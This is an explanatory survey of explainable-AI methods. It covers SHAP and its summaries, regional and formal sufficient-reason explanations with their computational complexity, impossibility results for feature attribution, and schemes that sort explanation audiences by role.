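*M* is the number of features, and the sum runs over all *M*! orders *R* in which their values can become known one at a time. *P* is the set of features that come before *i* in the order *R*. *f*<sub>*x*</sub>(*S*) is the expected output for this input when only the values of the features in *S* are known. For each order, SHAP credits a feature with the change in the expected output when its value becomes known, then averages these changes over all the orders.

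Only Shapley values, among a broad class of attributions, have three properties: local accuracy, consistency and missingness. Local accuracy means that the values add up to the output minus the average output. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, that feature's value does not fall. Missingness means that a feature that never changes the expected output gets a value of zero. Lundberg and colleagues treat the subset method that Štrumbelj and Kononenko developed a decade earlier as a way of approximating Shapley values.

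The calculation is easy for a model with two features. Let *f* = *x*₁ · *x*₂, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average output is 0. For the input (+1, +1), the output is 1. If we learn *x*₁ first, the expected output stays at 0, because *x*₂ is as likely to be −1 as +1. Learning *x*₂ then raises it to 1, so *x*₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, *x*₁ gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a credit of ½.

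| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | SHAP value of *x*₁ | SHAP value of *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +½ | +½ |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −½ | −½ |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +½ | +½ |

### From thousands of explanations to one chart

SHAP values are slow to compute for most models. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm for models made of decision trees, which let them explain every case in a dataset and combine the results. One of their models used 79 features, such as age, sex and blood pressure, to predict the risk of death for 14,407 people whom US researchers had examined in the early 1970s.

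The simplest summary is a bar chart of each feature's mean absolute SHAP value. Lundberg and colleagues prefer a summary plot, which has a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each person, positioned by their SHAP value. Some medical tests scored low on the bar chart but had a long tail of dots on the right of the summary plot, because they had a very large effect on the predictions for a few people. These tails always pointed towards higher risk, which Lundberg and colleagues attribute to there being many more ways to die abnormally early than to live abnormally long.

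A dependence plot shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the SHAP values differed because the model treated high blood pressure as more dangerous in younger people. Lundberg and colleagues separated such effects with SHAP interaction values, which assign credit to pairs of features as well as to single features. These values showed that the difference in risk between men and women was largest at about age 60.

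They also used SHAP to explain a model's errors. In a simulated deployment of a model that predicted how long hospital procedures would take, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The swap was not noticeable in the overall error, but the part of the error attributed to one of the rooms changed visibly at that point.

Despite these alternatives, the bar chart's ranking is still the usual way to report SHAP for a whole model, according to *φ-Table* (2025). The chart doesn't show whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. For the product model, the mean absolute value is ½ for both features, so the chart correctly shows that they matter equally. But the model (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 produces the same chart, even though raising *x*₁ always raises its output. In the product model, raising *x*₁ raises the output half the time and lowers it the other half. Averaging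 the signed values instead is worse, because the average is 0 for both features in both models.

Partial dependence fails on the product in a different way. The curve for *x*₁ is PD₁(*a*) = E[*f*(*a*, *X*₂)], the average output with *x*₁ set to *a*. For the product, this is *a* times the average of *x*₂. That average is 0, so the curve is flat, as if the output did not depend on *x*₁. Yet the curve is an average of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which all slope. As *x*₁ goes from −1 to +1, the output rises from −1 to +1 when *x*₂ is +1 and falls from +1 to −1 when *x*₂ is −1.

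| Summary | Result for *x*₁ · *x*₂ | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean SHAP value | 0 for both features | That the features matter at all |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | ½ for both features | The direction of the effect, and that it depends on the other feature |
| Partial dependence curve | Flat | The slope of every individual curve |
| ICE curves | Half rise, half fall | Which feature decides between rising and falling, unless the plot marks it |
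| Submodular pick, applied to the SHAP values | Any one case gives full coverage | The cases with the opposite signs |

A plot of ICE curves loses the least information, but it has one line for every case. ICE can reasonably be classified as either local or global, since each curve describes one case and the full set covers the whole dataset. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) counts ICE plots as global, whereas *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) counts ICE curves as local.

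The healthcare guide also advises against using SHAP to show the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk, which is the purpose of a dependence plot. On the product model, the dependence plot does better than the partial dependence curve, because it has dots at +½ and −½ for each value of *x*₁, so a reader can at least see that something besides *x*₁ affects the prediction.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that averaging SHAP values caused a similar loss in a language model, where the features were patterns of internal activity. For 100 sentences, it compared the effects of switching features off with each sentence's own SHAP values and with averaged ones. The individual values were better at predicting the direction of each effect. They also seemed better at ranking the features by importance, but this advantage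 disappeared when only features active in the sentence were compared.

### Explaining one region at a time

Researchers use different terms for explanations that cover a group of cases, rather than one case or all of them. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) call an explanation local if it covers a single observation or a subset of the possible inputs. Herbinger and colleagues call explanations of such subsets regional.

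Lundberg and colleagues grouped people by their explanations instead of their features. Two people with different medical records are in the same group if the model gives them a similar risk for similar reasons. Grouping by explanations also avoids having to decide how many kilograms of body weight count as much as a year of age, because all SHAP values are in the units of the model's output.

However, such groups inherit any faults in the SHAP values, and Amoukou and Brunel argue that these values have a serious one. They can give credit to a feature that has no effect on the prediction. Imagine a lender that scores employed applicants by their income and self-employed applicants by their savings, both measured relative to the average. Half the applicants are employed, and the three features are independent. An employed applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 2 gets a score of 1. The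 SHAP values are 0.75 for income, 0.5 for savings and −0.25 for employment status. They add up to 1, as they should, but changing this applicant's savings would not change the score. Savings get credit because SHAP averages over the orders in which the features can be revealed, and some orders reveal savings before employment status, when there is still an even chance that savings count. Amoukou and Brunel prove that this can happen in any model that applies different linear rules in different regions, as many neural networks do. They find that LIME has trouble with such models too.

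Their alternative, R-LOCO, trains one model with all the features and then one more for each feature, with that feature left out. For every past case, it records how much worse the prediction becomes when each feature is missing. It then groups cases with similar records and uses each group's averages to explain its members. The lender's employed applicants would form a group in which leaving out savings makes no difference, so savings would correctly get zero. A new applicant joins the group whose members they most resemble, but this may be the wrong group, because applicants with similar records need not have similar features. Another drawback is that R-LOCO compares newly trained models, so it measures how useful a feature is for making predictions, which may differ from how the lender's existing model uses it.

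GRANITE, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, defines its regions by rules, splitting the inputs as a decision tree does. It chooses splits that make different explanation methods agree. In one example, the model includes the term 3*x*₁*x*₂, where *x*₂ is +1 or −1. Methods that use *x*₁ alone give it an average effect of zero, while methods that count interactions in full give it a large one. After a split on *x*₂, they all give a slope of +3 in one region and −3 in the other. The methods can also disagree when features are correlated, because some then attribute part of one feature's effect to another, and splitting can reduce this too.

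To decide where to split, *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures how much an average conceals by the spread of the individual effects around it. In the product model, the individual outputs at either value of *x*₁ are +1 and −1 around a mean of 0, so the spread is 1. After a split on *x*₂, all the curves within each region coincide, so the spread is 0. Two statements then describe the model completely: the output equals *x*₁ when *x*₂ is +1, and −*x*₁ when *x*₂ is −1.

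Regions work well here because one split removes the whole interaction. If the model multiplied ten such features together, a tree would have to fix nine of them before the effect of the tenth became constant, which takes 2⁹ = 512 regions. That is too many for a person to read, and someone who looked up only their own region would have something close to a local explanation again.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

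Applicants often want to know whether they would have a better chance if they earned more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for many common feature attribution methods, a positive value for income isn't enough to conclude that they would.

Their main theorem applies to attributions that are complete and linear. Attributions are complete if they add up to the model's output minus its average output over some baseline, such as the training data. They are linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the input being explained.

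Suppose, for example, that income is a model's only feature. Completeness alone then determines income's attribution, which is *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f*. If the applicant's score and the average are both 0.5, the attribution is 0, whether a slightly higher income would raise the score, lower it, or leave it unchanged. If we lower the scores of people with very different incomes until the average is 0.2, the attribution becomes +0.3, although the model hasn't changed near the applicant's income.

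Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. They show that for any behaviour in response to one feature near the input, and any number, there is a model that behaves exactly that way near the input and for which the feature's attribution is that number. The proof continues the model outside the neighbourhood with straight pieces, chosen to give the average the required value. The baseline must therefore include some inputs outside the neighbourhood, and the family of possible models must be rich enough to contain such continuations. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods work correctly on them.

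The theorem states the consequence in terms of a test. A user looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with income and that it falls. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of rejecting it when it is false, each taken for the least favourable model. For any complete and linear method,

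specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and so does equally well.

This is a worst-case result, and the least favourable model may be one that training would never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed that objection in two ways. First, they considered simple models of the form *ax*ⁿ − *x*, with *a* drawn from a normal distribution. At *x* = 1, for suitable baselines, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in more than a quarter of the models. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the predictions by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random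 guessing in almost every case. Simple gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

They recommend a much simpler approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output can change no faster than *L* times the change in the feature, that we let the feature vary over a range δ, and that we want to detect any change in the output of at least ε. With *n* runs at random points, the probability of detecting it is

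1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

For *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly if several features may change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features. For a single feature, the runs trace a short piece of the applicant's ICE curve, so the old, simple ICE plot is a better answer to the applicant's question than a SHAP value.

### Replies and further limits

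*InstaSHAP* (2025) replies that we can easily answer all these questions with SHAP if we treat it as a function instead of a single number. In the example with one feature, the attribution at any income is the score minus a constant, so comparing the attributions at 27,000 and 28,000 shows whether the score is rising. This is correct, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what a user can learn from the attribution at one input. An applicant normally receives only that one attribution. *InstaSHAP* argues that SHAP's real weakness is its handling of interactions between features. Tests that change one feature at a time cannot reveal this weakness.

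Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, trace the problem to the axioms. They show that completeness, linearity and the common requirement that a feature with no influence gets zero together leave very little freedom in how to explain a smooth model. They keep only linearity and build attributions from the simplest functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With one natural choice of attributions for these functions, a feature's attribution is the value of its partial dependence curve at the input. This method isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But a single point on a curve doesn't reveal the slope either, and in the product model both features would get zero.

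*VARSHAP* (2025) addresses the criticism that SHAP depends on how the model behaves far from the input by basing attributions on local variance instead. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines which models a set of SHAP values can rule out. If the model could be almost anything, many different models will fit both the known outputs and the SHAP values, so the explanation may add nothing. If we know the model belongs to a limited family, the same values can be informative. A lender could therefore make its SHAP values more useful by choosing a simpler kind of model and telling applicants which kind it is.

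Scores for single features also have limits in cases that Bilodeau and colleagues do not cover. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that these scores can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that scoring the group as a whole solves this. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME and partial dependence for giving importance to features that have no statistical connection with the quantity the model is meant to predict. For example, a model that estimates people's weight from a scale reading and the weight of their clothes has to subtract the clothes, so they get a substantial attribution even if their weight is unrelated to body weight. This attribution describes the model correctly, and misleads only readers who take it as an explanation of what makes people heavy.

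*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose a lender records both gross income and take-home pay, which carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may differ in which they use more. A faithful ranking would put gross income first for one model and take-home pay first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore give applicants a different main reason each time, even if its decisions never changed.

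## Which is harder to compute, a global or a local explanation?

SHAP gives each feature a number, but the numbers don't show which features were enough to determine the output. Researchers in formal explainable AI define explanations that guarantee properties like this. Because the definitions are exact, researchers can also prove how much computation an explanation needs. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) used this approach in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* and found that whether a global or a local explanation is harder to compute depends on the model and on the kind of explanation. The global one isn't always harder, even though it has to hold for every input.

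### Features that settle the output

A local sufficient reason is a set of features that settle the output for one input, whatever values the other features take. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a set of features *S*, the condition is

*f*(*x*<sub>*S*</sub>; *z*<sub>rest</sub>) = *f*(*x*) for every *z*,

where the left side is the output when the features in *S* keep their values from *x* and all the others take theirs from *z*. A global sufficient reason is a set that meets this condition for every input *x*.

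A model with two features, each 0 or 1, might output *x*₁ AND *x*₂, which is 1 only if both features are 1. For the input (0, 1), the set {1} is a local sufficient reason, because *x*₁ = 0 makes the output 0 whatever *x*₂ is. Likewise, {2} is a local sufficient reason for (1, 0). Neither set is sufficient globally, because when either feature is 1, the output depends on the other. Only {1, 2} is sufficient for every input.

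In the lender's decision tree, the refused applicant's income and years in the job together are a local sufficient reason, because the tree would refuse this person at any level of debt. For someone with debts of 50% of income, debt alone is enough. The global sufficient reason contains all three features. It is much less informative than the lender's three rules, because it lists the features that matter but not how the model uses them.

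### Contrastive reasons and hitting sets

A local contrastive reason is a set of features whose values could be changed to alter the output. It resembles a counterfactual explanation but leaves out the new values. The refused applicant has two minimal contrastive reasons, {income} and {years in the job}. A global contrastive reason is a set that can change the output for every input.

Bassan and colleagues prove that every global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. Otherwise, we could change some output by changing only features outside the global reason, which should not affect the output. A hitting set of a collection of sets is a set that shares a member with each of them. The smallest global sufficient reason is therefore the smallest hitting set of all the local contrastive reasons across all inputs. The same relationship holds between global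 contrastive reasons and local sufficient ones.

To illustrate this, Bassan and colleagues suppose that the local contrastive reasons are {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No feature is in all three, so a hitting set needs at least two features. {2, 4} works, because feature 2 is in the first two sets and feature 4 is in the last two. The example shows how hitting sets work, but these three sets can't be any model's complete list, because {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {2, 6} also hit all three and a model has only one minimal global sufficient reason.

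### One global reason, many local ones

To see why, suppose that changing features 1 and 2 together changes the output for some input. If we change them one at a time, the output must change at one of the two steps, and each step changes only one feature. So feature 1 or feature 2 must be a contrastive reason on its own, perhaps for a different input. The same argument works for larger sets.

A global sufficient reason must include every feature that can change the output on its own for at least one input, and it needs no others. So there is exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, meaning one from which we can't remove any feature. Bassan and colleagues prove this differently, by showing that the features shared by any two global sufficient reasons also form a global sufficient reason.

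Local reasons can far outnumber global ones. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least half of its features are 1, and every feature of a given input is 1. Any half of the features then guarantees the output, and no smaller set does. There are 252 such sets with 10 features, 184,756 with 20, and more than 155 million with 30. The only minimal global reason is the full list of features.

A program can find the global reason by starting with all the features and removing unnecessary ones in any order. For a local reason, the order matters. The program will end with a set that it can't reduce further, but a different set may be smaller.

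### Measuring the difficulty

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the computation they require in the worst case grows with their size. Here, size means the size of the model and the number of its features.

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.
- NP contains yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, if someone asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to 100, the numbers themselves are the proof. In coNP, it is every "no" that has such a proof.
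- Σ₂ᵖ contains harder questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?", and Π₂ᵖ contains their opposites.
- #P contains problems of counting solutions.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Bassan and colleagues combined earlier results, mostly on local explanations, with their own on global ones. In their terms, a feature is necessary if every sufficient reason contains it, and redundant if any sufficient reason that contains it stays sufficient without it. A feature is globally necessary or globally redundant if this holds for every input. The "tree" columns also cover decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin.

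| Question | Linear model, local | Linear model, global | Tree, local | Tree, global | Neural network, local | Neural network, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | P | coNP-complete | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most *k* features? | P | coNP-complete | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete (diagrams) | P | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
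| Is this feature necessary? | P | P | P | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How often does the output stay the same if we fix this set? | #P-complete | #P-complete | P | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Finding a smallest sufficient set is thus harder globally for linear models, and harder locally for trees and neural networks.

A linear model adds up points. Suppose a scorecard gives 3, 5, 9 and 14 points for four facts about an applicant and half a point for a fifth, and the pass mark is 17.25. For an applicant with all five, we find a smallest sufficient set by fixing the facts worth the most points first. The 14 points alone are not enough, but adding the 9 makes 23, which guarantees approval.

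The global question is whether the half point could matter to anyone. It matters only if some of the other four numbers add up to exactly 17, as 3 and 14 do. If the pass mark were 16.25, it would never matter, because no combination adds up to 16. Checking this means solving the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. Four numbers have only 16 combinations, but sixty have more than a billion billion. However, the problem is hard only when the numbers can be very large. If a real scorecard awards whole points up to 100, a program can keep a list of the possible totals, so NP-completeness is no reason to think that a bank would struggle.

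For a tree, the global check compares pairs of leaves with different outputs. If the paths to two such leaves don't disagree on any feature in the set, the set isn't sufficient. The lender's tree has two leaves that approve and two that refuse, so the check compares four pairs. Checking one local reason is just as easy, but there may be too many candidates to check them all.

Redundancy in an ordinary tree is also easy to test locally. For each leaf with the opposite output, we list the features that would have to change to reach it, then discard any list that includes every feature on a shorter list. A feature is redundant if it appears on none of the remaining lists. For the refused applicant, the lists are {income} and {years in the job}, so debt is redundant. The coNP-complete entry therefore applies only to diagrams.

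Both kinds of explanation are hard to compute for neural networks. But computing a global explanation takes only about one call per feature to a verifier, a program that checks whether a network has a given property. No comparable shortcut is known for local explanations.

### Is the global task always harder?

The gaps for linear models and trees exist only if P differs from NP. Most computer scientists believe it does, but nobody has proved it. For neural networks, the gaps in finding a smallest sufficient set and in redundancy require the stronger assumption that NP differs from coNP. The gap in necessity requires only that P differs from NP.

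On those assumptions, global explanations are not always harder to compute than local ones. Of the fifteen comparisons in the table, the global question is harder in three, the local question is harder in four, and both are in the same class in the other eight. For a neural network, which one is harder depends on whether we ask about necessity or redundancy.

The results also depend on what counts as a global explanation. The minimal global sufficient reason is easy to find partly because it contains so little. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies a different kind, a condition that every input must meet to receive a particular output. In the lender's tree, everyone who gets a loan has debts of 40% of income or less. Such a condition could be more useful to an applicant than a list of features, and it can expose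 bias, for instance if every successful applicant has to be male. But it can also be incomplete, because Calautti and colleagues allow conditions joined by "and" but not a general "or". They could not add that an applicant also needs either the income or the years in the job.

Checking such a condition is easy for trees and linear models but coNP-complete for neural networks. Checking a global sufficient reason, however, is coNP-complete even for linear models. So whether a linear model is easy to explain globally depends on the kind of explanation.

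### Easy to compute is not easy to understand

All these results concern how hard an explanation is to compute, not how hard it is for a person to understand. A decision tree with 10,000 leaves counts as easy to explain globally because a program can compare its leaves in polynomial time, although nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "computational interpretability" to distinguish this property from human understanding.

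An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, for example by majority vote. Several kinds of local explanation remain easy to compute for an ensemble of a few decision trees, but the same explanations become hard to compute for an ensemble of just two linear models. Yet a person might well prefer two linear models written as short scorecards to three large trees.

The 2024 results on linear models also suggest that complexity class is a poor measure of readability. For every global question in the table except necessity, a linear model is in the same complexity class as a neural network, even though anyone can read a short list of weights.

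### Explanations that hold most of the time

A strict global reason has to include a feature even if it matters for only one input in a million, so it may list nearly everything. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a more tolerant version. A set *S* is a global probabilistic explanation at level δ if

E<sub>*x*</sub>[ Pr<sub>*z*</sub>( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z*<sub>*S*</sub> = *x*<sub>*S*</sub> ) ] ≥ δ.

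We draw a random input *x*, then a random input *z* that matches *x* on the features in *S*. The model must give both the same output with probability at least δ. The local version keeps *x* fixed. The probabilities for *x*₁ AND *x*₂, with all four inputs equally likely, are as follows.

| Set *S* | Local, for the input (1, 0) | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| {1} | 0.5 | 0.75 |
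| {2} | 1 | 0.75 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 0), fixing *x*₁ lowers the local probability from 0.75 to 0.5, because it excludes the inputs with *x*₁ = 0, which all give the output 0. The global probability never falls when we add a feature. But the minimal global explanation is no longer unique. At δ = 0.7, both {1} and {2} are minimal, and in general there can be exponentially many.

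Because the global probability never falls when features are added, a simple algorithm still works. It starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers the probability least. When it can't remove any single feature without going below δ, it can't remove any group of them either, so the set is minimal. With a local explanation, it may be possible to remove two features together even when neither can be removed alone.

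If the features are independent, a computer can find a minimal global probabilistic explanation of a decision tree in polynomial time, but it can't find a minimal local one in polynomial time unless P equals NP. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a computer can find a minimal global probabilistic explanation in polynomial time for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. It can't find a minimal local one in polynomial time for neural networks or ensembles of trees unless P equals NP.

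Finding the smallest set is harder than finding a minimal one. For a fixed dataset with independent features, Bassan and colleagues show that a similar algorithm, which adds features one at a time, finds a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For local sets, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a size within any bounded factor of the smallest unless P equals NP, even if the dataset contains a single record.

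When there are many features, a fixed dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) presents an algorithm that covers all possible inputs, provided each feature has a limited number of values and the features are independent. It also reverses the problem, in that the user chooses a maximum number of features, *k*, and the algorithm looks for the set with the lowest error, which is 1 minus the global probability above.

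The method writes the model as a sum of terms that each involve particular features. If *a* and *b* are +1 when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 and −1 when they are 0, and the output is also +1 or −1, then *x*₁ AND *x*₂ becomes

−½ + ½*a* + ½*b* + ½*ab*.

The error of a set is (1 − *W*)/2, where *W* is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms that involve no features outside the set. For {1}, these are the constant and the term in *a*, so *W* = ¼ + ¼ = ½ and the error is ¼, which matches the table because 1 − ¼ = 0.75. The algorithm queries the black box to estimate the large coefficients, discards features with little influence, and tries every set of up to *k* features from the rest.

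Koriche and Bounia prove that, with high probability, the result's error is within a chosen margin ε of the lowest possible. The running time is polynomial in the number of features but grows steeply as *k* or the number of values per feature increases, or as ε shrinks.

They compared the new algorithm with the simpler method of adding the best feature at each step. In one artificial test, a decoy feature helped on its own, while the other relevant features helped only as a complete group. The new algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs, whereas the simple method usually chose the decoy and stopped. On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the new algorithm found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the simple method. But the simple method's error was never more than 0.018 above the minimum, and it took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm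 took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features.

The proven guarantee ruled out little in these experiments. They used ε = 0.35, but the error can't exceed 0.5, because two random members of a group agree at least half the time, even if the group is evenly split. For a dataset on credit applications, the best three features had an error of 0.247. Adding 0.35 gives 0.597, so any set would have satisfied the guarantee.

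Those three features were whether the applicant had a checking account, whether the loan lasted more than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100. If two randomly chosen applicants match on all three, the network treats them differently about a quarter of the time. Koriche and Bounia keep *k* small because psychological research suggests that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables. But three yes-or-no questions still divide applicants into eight groups, and the explanation doesn't show which groups get the loan.

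## Expert users and lay users: schemes that sort explanations by audience

Koriche and Bounia kept their explanations to a few features because psychologists had studied how many a person can handle. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) wrote in *Explainable AI* that such attention to psychology was rare in explainable AI. They took their criticism from Alan Cooper's book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which argues that software is often hard to use because programmers design it for themselves. They thought AI researchers were making the same mistake with explanations, since the people who understood the models best were deciding what counted as a good explanation.

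Miller and colleagues' evidence was a small survey. The organisers of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI had compiled a reading list of 23 articles from researchers' suggestions. Miller and colleagues set aside one article, a review of psychological research, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explanation. One of the 17 derived its method from research on how people explain things. Four more cited such research, eleven did not, and one cited an article that they couldn't find. Of the 14 that presented something to test, only 4 tested it with data from experiments on people.

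Miller and colleagues call their survey illustrative. They counted citations and experiments, so the survey can't show that the explanations failed the people who needed them. The LIME paper, for example, scored zero for its use of social science, but Miller and colleagues praised it because LIME's developers had learned from their own experiments how people judge explanations.

The research they recommend is about how people explain things to one another. In their view, its most important finding is that a why-question contains a comparison, usually unspoken. "Why did this happen?" means "why did this happen rather than that?" Suppose the refused loan applicant has a colleague with the same income and debts who got a loan after eight years in the job. If the applicant means "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", the answer should include both low income and a short time in the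 job. If the applicant means "why me and not my colleague?", only the time in the job matters, because their incomes are the same. Both are requests from a lay person for a local explanation of the same decision, yet they need different answers.

Miller and colleagues also report that people expect to hear only one or two causes and tend to prefer a simple explanation even when a more complicated one is more likely to be true. They suggest that simple explanations could help establish trust. That is risky if the simple explanation is less accurate.

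### Two kinds of expert and four kinds of lay user

Researchers who build explanations for other people first need to know who those people are. Ras and colleagues divide expert users into two kinds and lay users into four, and illustrate all six with a self-driving car.

The experts are engineers and developers. An engineer knows the mathematics of neural networks and designs one that finds and identifies objects in video. A developer builds an application around the network, in this case a planning system that decides what the car will do. Engineers want to know how a network's settings affect its performance, while developers want to know how the network will behave in the situations the application must handle.

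The lay users are owners, end users, data subjects and stakeholders. The owner is the manufacturer that puts the planning system into a car, and the end user buys the car and travels in it. The data subjects are the pedestrians, houses and other cars that the cameras record. The stakeholders are the lawmakers who regulate such cars and the insurers who assess their risks. They have a legitimate interest in the system but no direct connection with it.

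This scheme classes users as "lay" by their distance from the network, not by their lack of technical skill. A car manufacturer presumably employs many engineers, but it counts as a lay user because it bought the planning system from someone else. Calling the manufacturer a "data subject" also stretches that term, which in EU law applies only to people.

### Do lay users mostly want local explanations?

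Ras and colleagues expect lay users to ask mostly for local explanations. They reason that a system can either fail to work as intended, for example because of a bug, or have effects that people find unacceptable. By the time lay users get the system, its makers have normally given some guarantee that it works, so the remaining concern is that a particular outcome may be wrong or unfair.

The argument is plausible, but Ras and colleagues did not ask any users, and some of their own examples count against it because they show lay users asking about a system's general behaviour. An insurer needs to know how a self-driving car behaves on all kinds of roads. Owners ask what an application can do, and end users ask why it doesn't do what the advertising promised.

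A local explanation is also a poor way to check whether a model is unfair. An applicant who suspects a lender of discrimination needs to know how it treats similar applicants from other groups, and one path through a decision tree doesn't show that. Ras and colleagues list biased data and unfair outcomes as two concerns that explanation methods can't resolve directly. Yet in their account, worries about fairness are a main reason lay users ask for local explanations.

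They also write that, as far as they know, no explanation methods for lay users exist, because interpreting the results of current methods requires knowledge of how the network works. Ideally, a method for lay users would use simple language to answer questions about every operation of an application. They admit this would be difficult because people could ask so many questions.

Lay people had already used LIME's explanations successfully in experiments, so the claim that no such methods existed was too strong. But their task was easy, because anyone can see that a word such as "Posting" is irrelevant. A patient would find it much harder to judge whether the highlighted part of a medical scan should have influenced a diagnosis.

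### One doctor in three positions

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people into six roles by what they do in relation to a system. One person can have several roles.

- Creators own the system or build it.
- Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs.
- Executors make decisions that take the outputs into account.
- Decision-subjects are the people whom those decisions affect.
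- Data-subjects are the people whose personal data the creators used to train the system.
- Examiners audit or investigate it.

At a lender, the staff who deal with customers are operators, and the more senior employees who decide what the staff should do with each output are executors. The applicant is the decision-subject. Earlier applicants are data-subjects, though Ras and colleagues use "data-subject" more broadly. At a bail hearing, the judge can be both operator and executor, and the defendant's lawyers become examiners if they appeal.

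Data-subjects in this narrower sense are an exception to the idea that lay users want local explanations. A person whose old loan record helped train a model receives no decision from it, so there is nothing to explain locally. Tomsett and colleagues think such a person may want to know how their data affects the system's outputs, or what would happen if the lender deleted it. Deleting a record has no effect on a neural network until somebody retrains it, but it immediately affects a model that looks up the most similar past cases.

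People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. An applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender may worry that applicants will use this knowledge to game the system. In a military example, a person the system has identified as a target would like to know how to avoid being recognised. The system's owner may therefore be most reluctant to give the explanation that would best help the affected person.

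*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), by the same five researchers, also proposes a scheme, which distinguishes four communities by their motives. Developers want to test and improve their applications, theorists want to advance the understanding of AI, ethicists want systems to be fair and accountable, and users want to decide whether and how to act on a system's outputs. Users are a very broad group, which at an insurance company includes the staff who use an AI tool, the director and the clients. Preece and colleagues note that users, unlike the other three communities, generally don't contribute to the research on explanation, which fits the complaint about researchers building for themselves.

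Preece and colleagues link these communities to methods through a distinction from software engineering. Verification means checking that a system is "built right", and validation means checking that it is the right system to build. They suggest, while admitting that they may be overgeneralising, that developers and theorists concentrate on verification and therefore prefer explanations that draw on a model's inner workings. Users and ethicists care more about what the system does, so post hoc explanations suit them better, especially similar examples from the training data. Preece and colleagues consider combining several layers in one explanation instead of producing a separate one for each community.

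We can see how these schemes differ by placing a doctor in each of them. Suppose a company sells a tool that helps diagnose cancer. The doctor might use it on her patients, might have helped the company develop it, or might be a patient herself.

| The doctor's position | Ras and colleagues | Tomsett and colleagues | Preece and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tool on patients | Lay user (end user) | Operator and executor | User |
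| Helped to develop it | Expert user, but only if she directly influenced how the company built the network | Creator | Developer |
| Is the patient | Lay user (data subject) | Decision-subject, perhaps also executor | User, perhaps also ethicist |

Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor is in medicine. The doctor chooses which treatments to offer and is responsible for that choice, but the patient or a representative, such as a parent, decides whether to go ahead. Preece and colleagues think an affected person may belong with the ethicists if they feel able to challenge the system.

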